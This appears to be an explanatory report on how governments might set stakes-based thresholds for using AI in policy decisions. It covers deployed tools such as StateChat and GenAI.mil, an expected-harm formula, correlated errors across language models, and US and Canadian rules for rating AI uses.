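# Setting thresholds for AI use in high-stakes government decisions

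## How governments use AI in policy work, and what a threshold would limit

Governments use language models to summarise reports, draft policy papers and sometimes suggest what to do. A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and writes documents. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on language models. An agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as running searches, sending messages or changing files.

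A threshold for government AI use is a rule that sets how much may be at stake, and how much of the work AI may do, before a use requires safeguards or is forbidden. One common safeguard is human review, in which an official examines an AI output and has the time, knowledge and authority to reject it. Another is scaffolding, which consists of the tests, source checks, records and access limits around a model, but not the human reviewer. The US Department of the Interior (2026) already uses a rough threshold. Its generative AI policy separates "high-impact" uses, the federal label for those that require a minimum set of safeguards, from all others, so that managers can match their caution to the risk.

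### The stages of a policy decision

A policy decision usually passes through six stages. Someone defines a problem, staff gather evidence, staff write options, other agencies comment, an official decides, and the government carries the decision out. Real decisions return to earlier stages and skip others, especially in a crisis, but the sequence is accurate enough to show where governments can use a language model.

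Suppose a foreign government announces that exporters of gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, must now apply for licences. A trade ministry has two weeks to advise its minister. The desk officer starts with forty embassy cables, a translated decree and a worried letter from a manufacturer. An AI model can condense all of it to a page in a minute. It can also suggest whether to call the problem a "supply shortage", which will make the minister think of stockpiles, or "economic coercion", which will make the minister think of retaliation.

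Staff then gather evidence from customs data, trade agreements and the firms affected. A model lets them process more material. The British government designed a tool called Consult to sort the responses to a public consultation in hours. The same analysis can take months and cost about £100,000 in consultants' fees, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT previews 'Humphrey' AI package for civil servants in £45bn productivity drive*. A companion tool, Parlex, searches parliamentary debates, so the ministry could see who had already raised the subject and what they wanted done.

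Once it has the evidence, the ministry could propose a stockpile, a subsidy for a domestic refinery, a complaint at the World Trade Organization or a tariff on something the other country sells. A model can draft all four, with costs and likely objections, and may add a fifth that nobody had thought of. If the model leaves out an option, the minister may never learn about it.

Other agencies comment next. The finance ministry objects to the subsidy, and the foreign ministry objects to the tariff. A model can merge their comments, identify conflicts between them and propose compromise wording. Each agency may also have used a model to help write its comment. If they used the same one, their opinions could be less independent than they appear.

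The minister then decides. A model can prepare the briefing, supply the hardest questions in advance, rank the options and recommend one. A minister with only ten minutes may simply sign. Carrying out the decision takes a legal order, a notice to importers, instructions to embassies and talking points for the press. A chatbot can draft these, and an agent could send the instructions, update the tariff tables in the customs system and watch shipments for evasion.

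Japan has a real and much shorter version of this chain. Officials there prepare the answers that ministers give in the Diet, the national parliament. Digital Today reported that one minister, Matsumoto, said staff had drafted his answer with Gennai, a government AI system, and checked the facts before he reviewed and approved the text. He found it hard to put a number on AI's share of the process.

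### The tools in use

The US State Department deployed its chatbot, StateChat, in 2024 and cleared it for sensitive but unclassified material. According to Smith (2026) in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, it grew from 150 testers to 8,000 in a second trial, then to 23,000 users by the end of its first quarter of live operation and more than 62,000 by June 2026. Diplomats use it mainly for research and writing, including the cables embassies send home. MeriTalk reported that the chatbot has users at 98% of US diplomatic posts and that the department plans to move on to groups of agents that complete complex workflows.

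How heavily people use StateChat is less clear. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helped pay for the tool, reports in *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* that it saves each user an average of two hours a week, and 20,000 hours a week in total across its top uses. Those figures imply about 10,000 users, a sixth of the 62,000. FedScoop reported in 2025 that the tool averaged about 10,000 users a week, so the 62,000 probably counts everyone the tool has reached, including people who seldom open it.

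The Pentagon, which now issues its announcements as the War Department (2025), launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 for all its civilian staff, contractors and military personnel. The platform began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. Officials have given inconsistent user counts. In June 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). In September one of his deputies, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million did so nearly every day, as Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. That same week Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure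 from a top official. Mazol's count is the most useful because it separates people who have tried the platform from the roughly half a million who rely on it for their daily work.

Much of that work is paperwork. Michael mentioned job descriptions, and reports to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time and now take five. The number of reports that Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). But the ChatGPT version of the platform also supports unclassified planning and policy work, according to a department release quoted in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Staff have also built more than 100,000 agents for particular tasks, and Mazol said the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks. US law has separate rules for national security systems,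 which are government information systems used for intelligence, military or related work. These rules include the presidential memorandum NSPM-11.

Japan opened a trial of Gennai, its government AI system, to about 100,000 government employees on 29 May 2026 and aims to reach about 180,000, according to the Digital Agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for “Government AI GENAI”* (2026). Staff use it to research laws and help draft answers for the Diet. In Britain, the trade ministry runs DBT Assist, which grew out of a shared government tool called Redbox. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes two years of adapting the tool for civil servants who handle "Official Sensitive" material, a marking for documents that need protection but fall below secret.

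These uses of AI are recent. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2023 index in which 70% of countries had used AI to improve internal processes, but only 33% had used it to improve policy design and implementation. None of the American and Japanese systems described here was in general use in 2023.

### The case for use, and the worries

Officials cite speed most often as the benefit of AI, but breadth of reading may be more important. State Department personnel produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023. At five minutes each, one day's cables would take more than 60 people a full working day to read. Nobody reads them all, so a tool that can search all of them should find facts that a tired desk officer would miss. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, goes further and recommends that the State Department model negotiations with AI and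 make promotion depend partly on how successfully diplomats use it.

The evidence for these benefits is limited, despite the number of users. In the State Department's survey, 90% of regular users reported saving time, but the 2,706 people who gave usable answers had volunteered, and the department cautioned against drawing statistical inferences from them. The survey also measured time and satisfaction, not accuracy. Some regular StateChat users who saved no time blamed the hours they spent verifying its outputs. Verification matters in Michael's example too, because part of the 200 hours that a report to Congress used to take went on reading the source papers, which is how staff notice that a figure is wrong.

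Using AI too little also carries risks, which a threshold set too low would bring on. The OECD counts inaction among the risks that governments should manage. A ministry that cannot get through its own files will negotiate badly against a company or foreign government that can. Staff without an approved tool may paste sensitive text into a public one; Michael observed that Pentagon employees were already using chatbots in their private lives. A government that delays adopting AI may have to adopt it hurriedly during an emergency, with nobody trained to spot its failures.

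Using AI in policy work also carries concrete risks. Language models sometimes state falsehoods in confident, fluent prose. They can also carry biases from their training data, which the Department of the Interior warns are hard to detect and remove. Officials are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should make them question it. A model used for advice can frame the choices and narrow the range of responses that seem acceptable. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that several models tended to escalate conflicts between states in crisis simulations. An AI agent can act on a mistake before anyone has read it. A minister who does not know why an option was removed cannot properly answer for the choice.

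### The two questions behind a threshold

Whether these worries should stop a particular use depends on the stakes and the AI's role. The stakes are the harm a wrong decision could do, judged by its size, whether anyone can reverse it, how far it spreads and how much time is left to correct it. The AI's role is how much the AI contributes to the decision, from correcting prose to choosing and carrying out the action.

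A rule based only on stakes would bar AI from any work on war, sanctions or major trade disputes. Officials could not ask a model to translate a rival's statement or check a draft treaty for contradictory clauses. The rule would withhold help where it is most useful, because a missed sentence does the most harm in this kind of work. It would also treat correcting spelling and recommending retaliation as equally serious violations, and officials tend to ignore rules of that kind.

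A rule based only on the AI's role fails in another way. Suppose a government permits all drafting support (using AI to write, summarise or translate material for decisions that officials make themselves) but forbids AI to choose anything. The rule would prohibit an AI agent from assigning meeting rooms but allow a model to summarise the intelligence on whether a missile launch is a test or an attack, even if the president had ten minutes to act and read nothing else.

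The name of a tool also doesn't show what role it plays in a decision. In June 2025 the State Department said it would use StateChat, the same chatbot that drafts its cables, to help pick the foreign service officers who sit on its promotion panels, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). The argument over whether a chatbot supplied the formula behind the US tariffs of April 2025 was also about AI's role, since nobody doubted that the stakes were high. Michael drew a similar distinction in military targeting. He said people still draw up the target lists "independent of AI", while AI could advise on the best moment to strike. The stakes are the same in both tasks, so whoever sets a threshold would have to decide whether advice on timing is a small enough part of the decision to allow.

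Existing controls on these tools, such as clearances for controlled unclassified information or Official Sensitive material, mostly limit what officials may enter into them, not which decisions may rest on the output. Michael compared the Pentagon's rules for AI with its rules for web browsers, which staff can also misuse. The comparison is fair for data handling, but it fails at the third stage of a policy decision, where AI can write the minister's options and a browser cannot.

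A better rule combines both questions, so that the higher the stakes, the less of the decision AI may supply without safeguards. The entries below are only an illustration of how the rule might apply to the gallium case.

| Task | AI corrects or translates | AI drafts the substance | AI chooses and acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling the ministry's meetings | Allow | Allow | Allow, and keep a record |
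| Guidance to importers on licences | Allow | Human review | Human review, after tests |
| A retaliatory tariff | Allow, with a check of key passages | Human review and source checks | Forbid |

Most of the corner cells are easy to fill in. The middle column is harder, because a draft can be anything from a tidy version of what officials already think to the only analysis they will see. The rows also need work. A retaliatory tariff clearly belongs in a lower row than a meeting schedule, but a ministry has thousands of decisions to place between them, and it needs a measure of the stakes that two officials could apply and get the same result.

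## Measuring what is at stake in a decision

Two officials can disagree about whether a decision is "serious" because the word covers several things. A tariff can cost billions, but a later government can still repeal it. A reply to a missile test may do no harm this week and lead to a war next month. Officials are more likely to agree if they rate separately how large the effects are, how widely they spread, how reversible they are, how long correcting them would take, how likely the decision is to cause escalation, and whether anyone can measure how well AI performs the task.

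### The six dimensions

The size of the loss is the damage a wrong decision does if nobody fixes it. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on almost every country. The formula divided the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from that country and halved the result, with a minimum rate of 10%. The published version had two other terms, which cancelled out only because the administration had set one of them, the response of import prices to tariffs, at 0.25. *President Trump’s Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, argued that the right value was 0.945 and that the administration had mistakenly used a figure for retail prices. The correction would have cut Lesotho's tariff from 50% to 13.2% and Vietnam's from 46% to 12.2%. US share prices had fallen 9% by the time the criticism appeared, though nobody can say how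 much of that fall the error caused.

The same number affected 57 economies, and with the corrected value all but 12 of them would have faced only the 10% minimum. Spread needs its own rating because two losses of equal size can be distributed very differently. If a government wrongly puts a firm on a sanctions list, the firm and its workers bear nearly all the harm, whereas a tariff might take the same total in small amounts from millions of shoppers. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes a similar distinction made by Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. People who put the individual first consider it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although a simple total treats the two as equal.

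Some decisions are only partly reversible. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's biggest tariffs in February 2026, but the ruling left open what would happen to $133 billion already collected, Fortune (2026) reported. By August the government had paid back $100 billion of the $166 billion it then owed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration pays out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds* (2026). In November lawyers for the importers were still asking for automatic refunds to every eligible company, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*. Shoppers may get nothing back, although the New York Federal Reserve estimated that about 26% of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices, according to James (2026) in *Trump's Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?* That lawsuit, over a later 10% tariff, also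 seeks refunds only for importers, who would not have to pass them on.

The time available to correct an error starts when the AI produces its output and ends when finding the mistake would no longer help. A diplomat can correct a mistranslated cable at any point before the meeting it concerns. A president may have only minutes if the country's policy is to launch its missiles on warning, before an enemy's missiles can destroy them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2025, Texas National Security Review) describes a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a live US warning computer. Because a realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, Lin concludes that an AI system combining those data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Someone would have needed time to look beyond the sensor data and discover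 the mistake.

Escalation is a step that raises the intensity of a conflict between states, from threats to the use of weapons. It is hard to predict because the harm depends on what another government does next. Lin imagines an AI system authorized to use non-nuclear means to attack the satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the same satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, its leaders may think someone is preparing a nuclear strike. The AI system would have increased the risk of nuclear war even though it had no connection to nuclear weapons. Trade decisions can escalate too. In the gallium case, a retaliatory tariff could prompt the other country to restrict a second metal.

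The last dimension is whether anyone can measure the AI's performance. A ministry can have a model and its own translators translate a thousand old cables, then compare the results. It cannot check advice on how to respond to a missile test this way, because nobody knows what would have followed from a different reply. Human judgment is hard to assess for the same reason. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a long series of similar battles could show which. Poor measurability leaves officials without evidence that the AI is safe enough to use, even though it does no harm in itself.

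### A formula for expected harm

Several of these dimensions fit into one estimate:

expected harm = n × p × (1 − d) × L

In this formula, n is the number of times officials use AI for the task, p is the chance of a serious error in each use, d is the chance that review catches the error in time, and L is the loss if review misses it. Size, spread and irreversibility all raise L. Lack of time lowers d, because a reviewer will catch less in ten minutes than in a week.

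Suppose a ministry uses AI once to help set a tariff. The numbers in this example and those that follow are invented. The chance of a serious error is 2%, and an uncaught error would cost $1 billion. If review catches 90% of errors, the expected harm is 1 × 0.02 × 0.10 × $1 billion, or $2 million. If review catches only 50%, five times as many errors get through, and the expected harm rises to $10 million. The better review of this one decision is therefore worth up to $8 million to the ministry.

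Small errors add up when n is large. Suppose a foreign ministry uses AI to translate 100,000 documents a year, with the same 2% error rate. Reviewers catch half of the errors, and each one they miss costs $2,000. The expected harm is again $2 million. The two cases call for different treatment, though, because the translation office loses about $2 million every year and can budget for it, while the tariff decision carries a 2-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion loss.

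Each of these figures should be compared with the harm that staff would do without AI, rather than with zero. Suppose staff working alone make a serious error in 3% of tariff decisions and reviewers catch 90% of those errors, leaving an expected harm of $3 million. An AI with a 2% error rate and equally good review would reduce the expected harm by $1 million. But if reviewers catch only half of the AI's errors, perhaps because it writes fluently, the expected harm is $7 million higher than with staff alone, even though the AI makes fewer errors. The share of errors that reviewers catch has to be measured in experiments with real reviewers.

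Human judgment could be much better. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* draws on surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 estimates of how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, while those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Two minutes of training made the officials significantly less overconfident.

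However, the survey captured quick intuitions, and officials put more effort into real decisions. The article also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. A ministry therefore needs to measure its own staff on the same task, with the same amount of time.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the standard for AI in defence and other safety-critical work. They argue that AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human failure, so an AI system with the same average error rate as a human is not necessarily as safe. The older practice was to start with an absolute limit. For nuclear power, Starr proposed a maximum of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life.

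They are right that a reviewer who knows how tired economists go wrong may not look for the mistakes a model makes, and the formula can account for this through d. But an absolute limit cannot determine whether to use AI for a decision that the government has to make anyway. If staff would also exceed the limit, rejecting an AI that would do better than they would leaves the public worse off. Comparing AI with staff shows whether AI makes the decision safer, but the absolute limit is still needed to judge whether the whole process is safe enough, with or without AI.

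### Where the formula fails

Nobody can estimate p well for a rare crisis. Suppose a model completes 30 simulated crises without a serious error. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true error rate could still be almost 10%. A ministry would need about 3,000 simulations without an error to show that the rate was below 0.1%, and the simulations would have to resemble a real crisis closely enough for the result to apply to one.

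The loss may also have no upper limit. Suppose a bad answer to a missile test has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a war that costs $10 trillion. That possibility adds $100 million to the expected harm, or $10 million if the chance is one in a million. An official could not determine from any evidence which probability is right, yet the choice between them would affect the result more than everything else in the calculation. A dollar figure also captures little of the harm of a war that kills millions of people.

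The third problem arises when many offices use the same model. Suppose 100 offices each face a 2% chance of error. If their errors are independent, the ministry can expect a few scattered mistakes. If they all share the model's blind spots, there is a 2% chance that all 100 make the same mistake at once, and otherwise none do. The average is two errors in both cases, so the formula gives the same answer, but it understates the danger of shared errors if 100 simultaneous errors do more than 100 times the harm of one. That could easily happen if the offices are supposed to check each other's work.

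Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them.

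Newer models show the same pattern. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, including the then-leading ones. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). This is about two and a half times the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models, though 17 cases are too few for a precise estimate. A department that offers its staff Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok therefore has less protection than three independent advisers would give it.

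Shared errors also reduce d when one model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model drafts and accepts 10% of false claims, and a second model checks the draft and accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time, so the checker catches 95% of the drafter's errors. In one of their tests, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.26 between the errors of models from different families. With that correlation, the joint error rate rises to 2.2%, and the checker catches only 78% of the drafter's errors. In the worst case, the drafter also accepts every false claim the checker accepts, and the checker catches 50%.

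Choosing a checker from a different model family made little difference in tests of 15 models. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. The checker's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

### Scoring four decisions

Where the formula fails, officials can still rate the dimensions. The table below gives illustrative scores from 1 (little concern) to 5 (extreme concern). The scores for size and spread leave out any later escalation, which has its own column.

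| Decision | Size | Spread | Hard to reverse | Short of time | Escalation | Hard to measure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a routine cable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Setting tariff rates for many countries | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Listing a firm for sanctions | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Answering a missile test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 19 |

The sanctions decision gets a 4 for reversibility because banks may cut off a wrongly listed firm at once, and the firm could go bankrupt before officials correct the list. The decision scores low on measurement difficulty because ownership records can often show whether the listing was right. The response to a missile test gets a 1 for size because a statement or a naval exercise costs little in itself.

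Suppose the government forbids AI to choose the response in any decision that scores 20 or more. The rule would keep AI from setting the tariffs but let it choose the response to a missile test. The missile test scores 5 for escalation, but its total is below 20 because its scores for size and spread are low.

An override rule corrects this by placing any decision with a 5 on any dimension in the top tier, whatever its sum. US information security has long had a similar rule. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from the US standards agency NIST, rates the harm from a breach as low, moderate or high on three counts: loss of secrecy, improper changes to data and loss of access. Under a companion standard, a single "high" makes the whole system high-impact. According to NIST's glossary, the rules for national security systems do not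 adopt this method.

Engineers who study how products fail commonly rank each possible failure by its severity, its frequency and the difficulty of detecting it, then multiply the three ranks, much as the expected-harm formula multiplies L, p and 1 − d. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, likewise advises teams to deal with all high-severity failures first, regardless of the combined score. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, objects to doing arithmetic on ranks. Ranks show that 5 is worse than 4, but not by how much, so adding them has no clear meaning. In the table, the step from 1 to 2 might represent a few thousand dollars and the step from 4 to 5 a war. An override avoids this problem because it depends only on the highest score.

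It does make the top tier sensitive to a single cautious rating. If nervous officials give every decision a 5 on at least one factor, reviewers will have no time for the decisions that need them. Accendo Reliability also warns against comparing one team's ratings with another's, which a government-wide threshold requires. Each score therefore needs a written definition. For reversibility, a 1 could mean that the same office can undo the decision within a day at no cost, and a 5 could mean that nobody can undo it. Two officials could then score twenty past decisions separately, and the ministry could rewrite any definition that led them to different scores.

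Lin avoids arithmetic by listing six conditions, each of which makes a use of AI in a nuclear force less risky:

- Mistakes have minor consequences, as when AI predicts which parts will soon need replacing.
- Companies are pursuing the same application or a similar one, so the military can learn from their experience.
- People have enough time to review the output, as when they select targets in advance and not during an attack.
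- Someone can check the output against a clear ground truth, which rules out tasks such as judging an enemy's intent.
- The rest of the system can keep working if the AI fails.
- A mechanism independent of the AI can limit the worst consequences of a failure.

Lin calls these criteria "incommensurate", meaning that no common scale can measure them all, and recommends looking at how many a use meets. Translating a routine cable meets all six. Choosing an answer to a missile test might meet only the fifth, since officials could still write a reply without the AI.

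Counting conditions has a similar weakness to adding. An AI that helps select nuclear targets in peacetime could meet several of the conditions, yet an error could be catastrophic. Lin's criteria are meant for comparing risks and do not set a limit. He notes that an AI able to launch missiles would be less dangerous if someone could disable a missile after launch, but he does not suggest building such an AI. A government that counts conditions therefore needs an override too.

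### Tiers, bans and case-by-case judgment

Once a government has rated its decisions, it can sort them into tiers with increasingly strict safeguards, ban AI from some, or judge each use separately.

Tiers help reviewers focus on the decisions where errors would do the most harm, and they let a desk officer know in advance what a task requires. Their main weakness is that officials can game them. An office that wants to avoid safeguards could submit 57 tariff rates as 57 separate, modest decisions. A ministry can prevent this by scoring the tariff programme as a whole and having someone outside the office assign the tier. Each rating also leaves a record that an auditor can challenge. Some decisions near the boundaries will still be put in the wrong tier, but the damage is limited if neighbouring tiers differ by one extra check rather than a complete change of rules.

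Bans suit decisions for which the formula gives no usable answer. If L has no limit and nobody can estimate p, a ban spares officials from inventing numbers. A ban is also easy to remember in a crisis, which helps explain why several governments have promised that humans will make any decision to launch nuclear weapons.

The best argument against a ban is that people make serious mistakes too. Officials who are right 57% of the time when they feel 90% sure are not obviously safer than AI, and Lin notes that AI could help resolve conflicting signals of an attack more quickly. But a government can lift a ban when better evidence arrives, while a nuclear war can't be undone. This reply is convincing only if the ban is narrow, because a broad one would also stop officials from using AI to help with reading and checking. However, a ban on the final choice alone may be too narrow. Lin describes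 an automated chain from sensors to a confident recommendation, in which a human leader would still make the decision but would have no other source of information.

Judging each use separately takes account of details that tiers and bans miss. Lin argues that the risk of an AI warning system depends on the nuclear force around it. A false alarm is more dangerous in a country that plans to launch on warning than in one whose missiles could survive an attack, a difference that a general category for "warning systems" would miss.

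Spending an hour reviewing each of the Pentagon's 100,000 or more AI agents would take more than 50 people a full year. Hurried reviewers would approve most of them, and different offices would reach different decisions on similar uses. A government could instead approve common uses as a class and separately review only those that are new or raise high stakes.

The three methods work best on different decisions. Tiers suit tasks that officials perform often enough to measure, such as translation. Separate review suits a sanctions listing, where the facts vary from firm to firm and a mistake may destroy a business. The government should forbid AI to choose the response to the missile test, because one error could start a war and no evaluation could show that such an error was unlikely.

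## Which decisions civilian government rules treat as high-stakes

The United States, Canada and the European Union sort civilian uses of AI by their stakes. US agencies set a single threshold and must apply the same basic safeguards to every use above it. Canadian departments score each system on a questionnaire and place it in one of four tiers. EU law lists high-risk uses. All three systems are designed mainly to prevent harm to individuals, such as an asylum seeker whose claim a computer might rank too low. Decisions about tariffs and treaties can harm far more people, but they fit poorly into any of these systems.

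### The United States: a single threshold

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, writes the American rules. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), set out the current ones in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21. It is dated 3 April 2025, one day after President Trump announced the "reciprocal" tariffs. AI is high-impact under these rules when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

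- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organisation
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive and classified information

Agencies classify their own uses, and a use can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. Vought listed 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Most concern physical danger or power over individuals: controlling traffic systems and vehicles, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers, granting benefits, and hiring or firing federal staff. Two are more relevant to trade and diplomacy. One is the "adjudication or enforcement" of sanctions, trade restrictions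 and controls on exports, investments or shipping. The other is translation, when the responses are legally binding or the conversation directly informs an agency's decision.

For every high-impact use, an agency must follow seven practices. Before launch, it must test the AI against expected real-world results and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. Once the AI is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision must be able to get human review and appeal. Users and the public must also be able to comment. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices, and since April 2026 they have had to stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

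An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that it is still justified. The agency publishes a summary. Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the practices where it can.

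The previous rules were stricter in most respects. Shalanda Young (2024), OMB's director under President Biden, issued them in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, or M-24-10. They defined two categories of AI. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. "Rights-impacting" AI affected the rights, opportunities or access to services of a specific person or organisation. Agencies had to follow nine practices for both categories and six more for rights-impacting AI. The additional six included telling people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and letting them choose a human instead where practicable.

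Vought merged the two categories and dropped both of those duties. He also removed the environment and the integrity of elections from the protected interests. Under Young's rules, only the chief AI officer could decide, after a documented risk assessment, that a listed use was not actually high-stakes. Now another official can make that decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, though the chief AI officer can reverse it. Vought also added the pilot exemption.

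One change broadened the rights category. Young's version covered only decisions "concerning a specific individual or entity". Vought left those words out, so a decision about a whole industry can in principle count if it significantly affects the rights or access of the firms in it.

Members of the public had asked for something closer to the Canadian or European approach. In *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to comments on the draft of M-24-10, OMB rejected tiers because a single threshold was "more streamlined". It also declined to write an exhaustive list of risky uses, since the government has too many missions for anyone to foresee them all. A single threshold is easier to apply, but it means that a tool that screens job applicants and one that controls a dam start from the same seven practices, and agencies have only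 a general instruction to keep their precautions proportionate to the risk.

### Canada: a score and four levels

Canada's rules come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. The directive covers systems that help make an "administrative decision" about a person or business. This is a decision, such as granting a permit, that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests.

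Government rules can cover an AI system that plays only a small part in a decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists, among its examples of covered systems, one that summarises a client's information for the officer deciding the case and a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. The directive does not cover a program that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age.

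The department that wants to use a system classifies it by completing the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, first when design begins and again before launch. The department must publish the final result. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce risk, worth up to 77.

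Suppose Canada required permits to import gallium, and a department built a model to recommend which firms should receive them. The last column below gives invented scores for this model.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Permit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
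| Total | 65 | 169 | 92 |

The model scores 92 of 169 points, or 54%, which puts it at Level III. The table below describes each level, and the safeguards in its last two columns come from the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Share of points | Usual effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | AI or an official | No special approval |
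| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | AI or an official | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | An official | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, perpetual | An official | The Treasury Board |

Other safeguards also increase with the level. Level I systems need no expert review, Level II systems need at least one reviewer and Level IV systems need at least two. Staff training ranges from none at Level I to recurring courses with proof of completion at Level IV. The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The amended directive keeps the four levels, which still determine the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement.

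A department can lower a system's level by taking measures to reduce risk. If these measures earn at least 80% of the 77 available points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. Suppose the permit model earns 64 points, or 83%. Its risk score falls from 92 to 78.2, which is 46% of the maximum, and the model drops from Level III to Level II. Under the 2023 text, it could then refuse a permit without an official making the final decision, and the deputy head would not have to approve the model. With 61 points, it would have stayed at Level III.

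Giving credit for precautions is reasonable, because a well-documented system with an appeals process is safer than one without. But good records and privacy controls don't make a wrong refusal less harmful to the firm, and the size of that harm is one reason to have a human decide. The deduction also makes Level IV hard to reach, because a system that qualifies for the deduction needs about 89% of the risk points instead of 76%.

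The scoring has another weakness. The instructions tell officials who don't know the answer to a question to pick the option with the lowest score, when the cautious choice would be the highest. A department that knows little about a model it has bought could therefore get a lower rating than one that has studied the same model and found problems.

Departments have published real assessments, so outsiders can check such scores. In one assessment, from the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a tool that sorts employment insurance work scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), gave one of its tools 52 points, which put it at Level II. Both assessments used older versions of the questionnaire, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the 92 in the example.

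A department that cannot meet a requirement must explain why when it requests an exception. The senior official responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer must approve the request before it goes to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board. The board, which is outside the department, makes the decision, whereas American agencies grant their own waivers.

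### The European Union: a list in law

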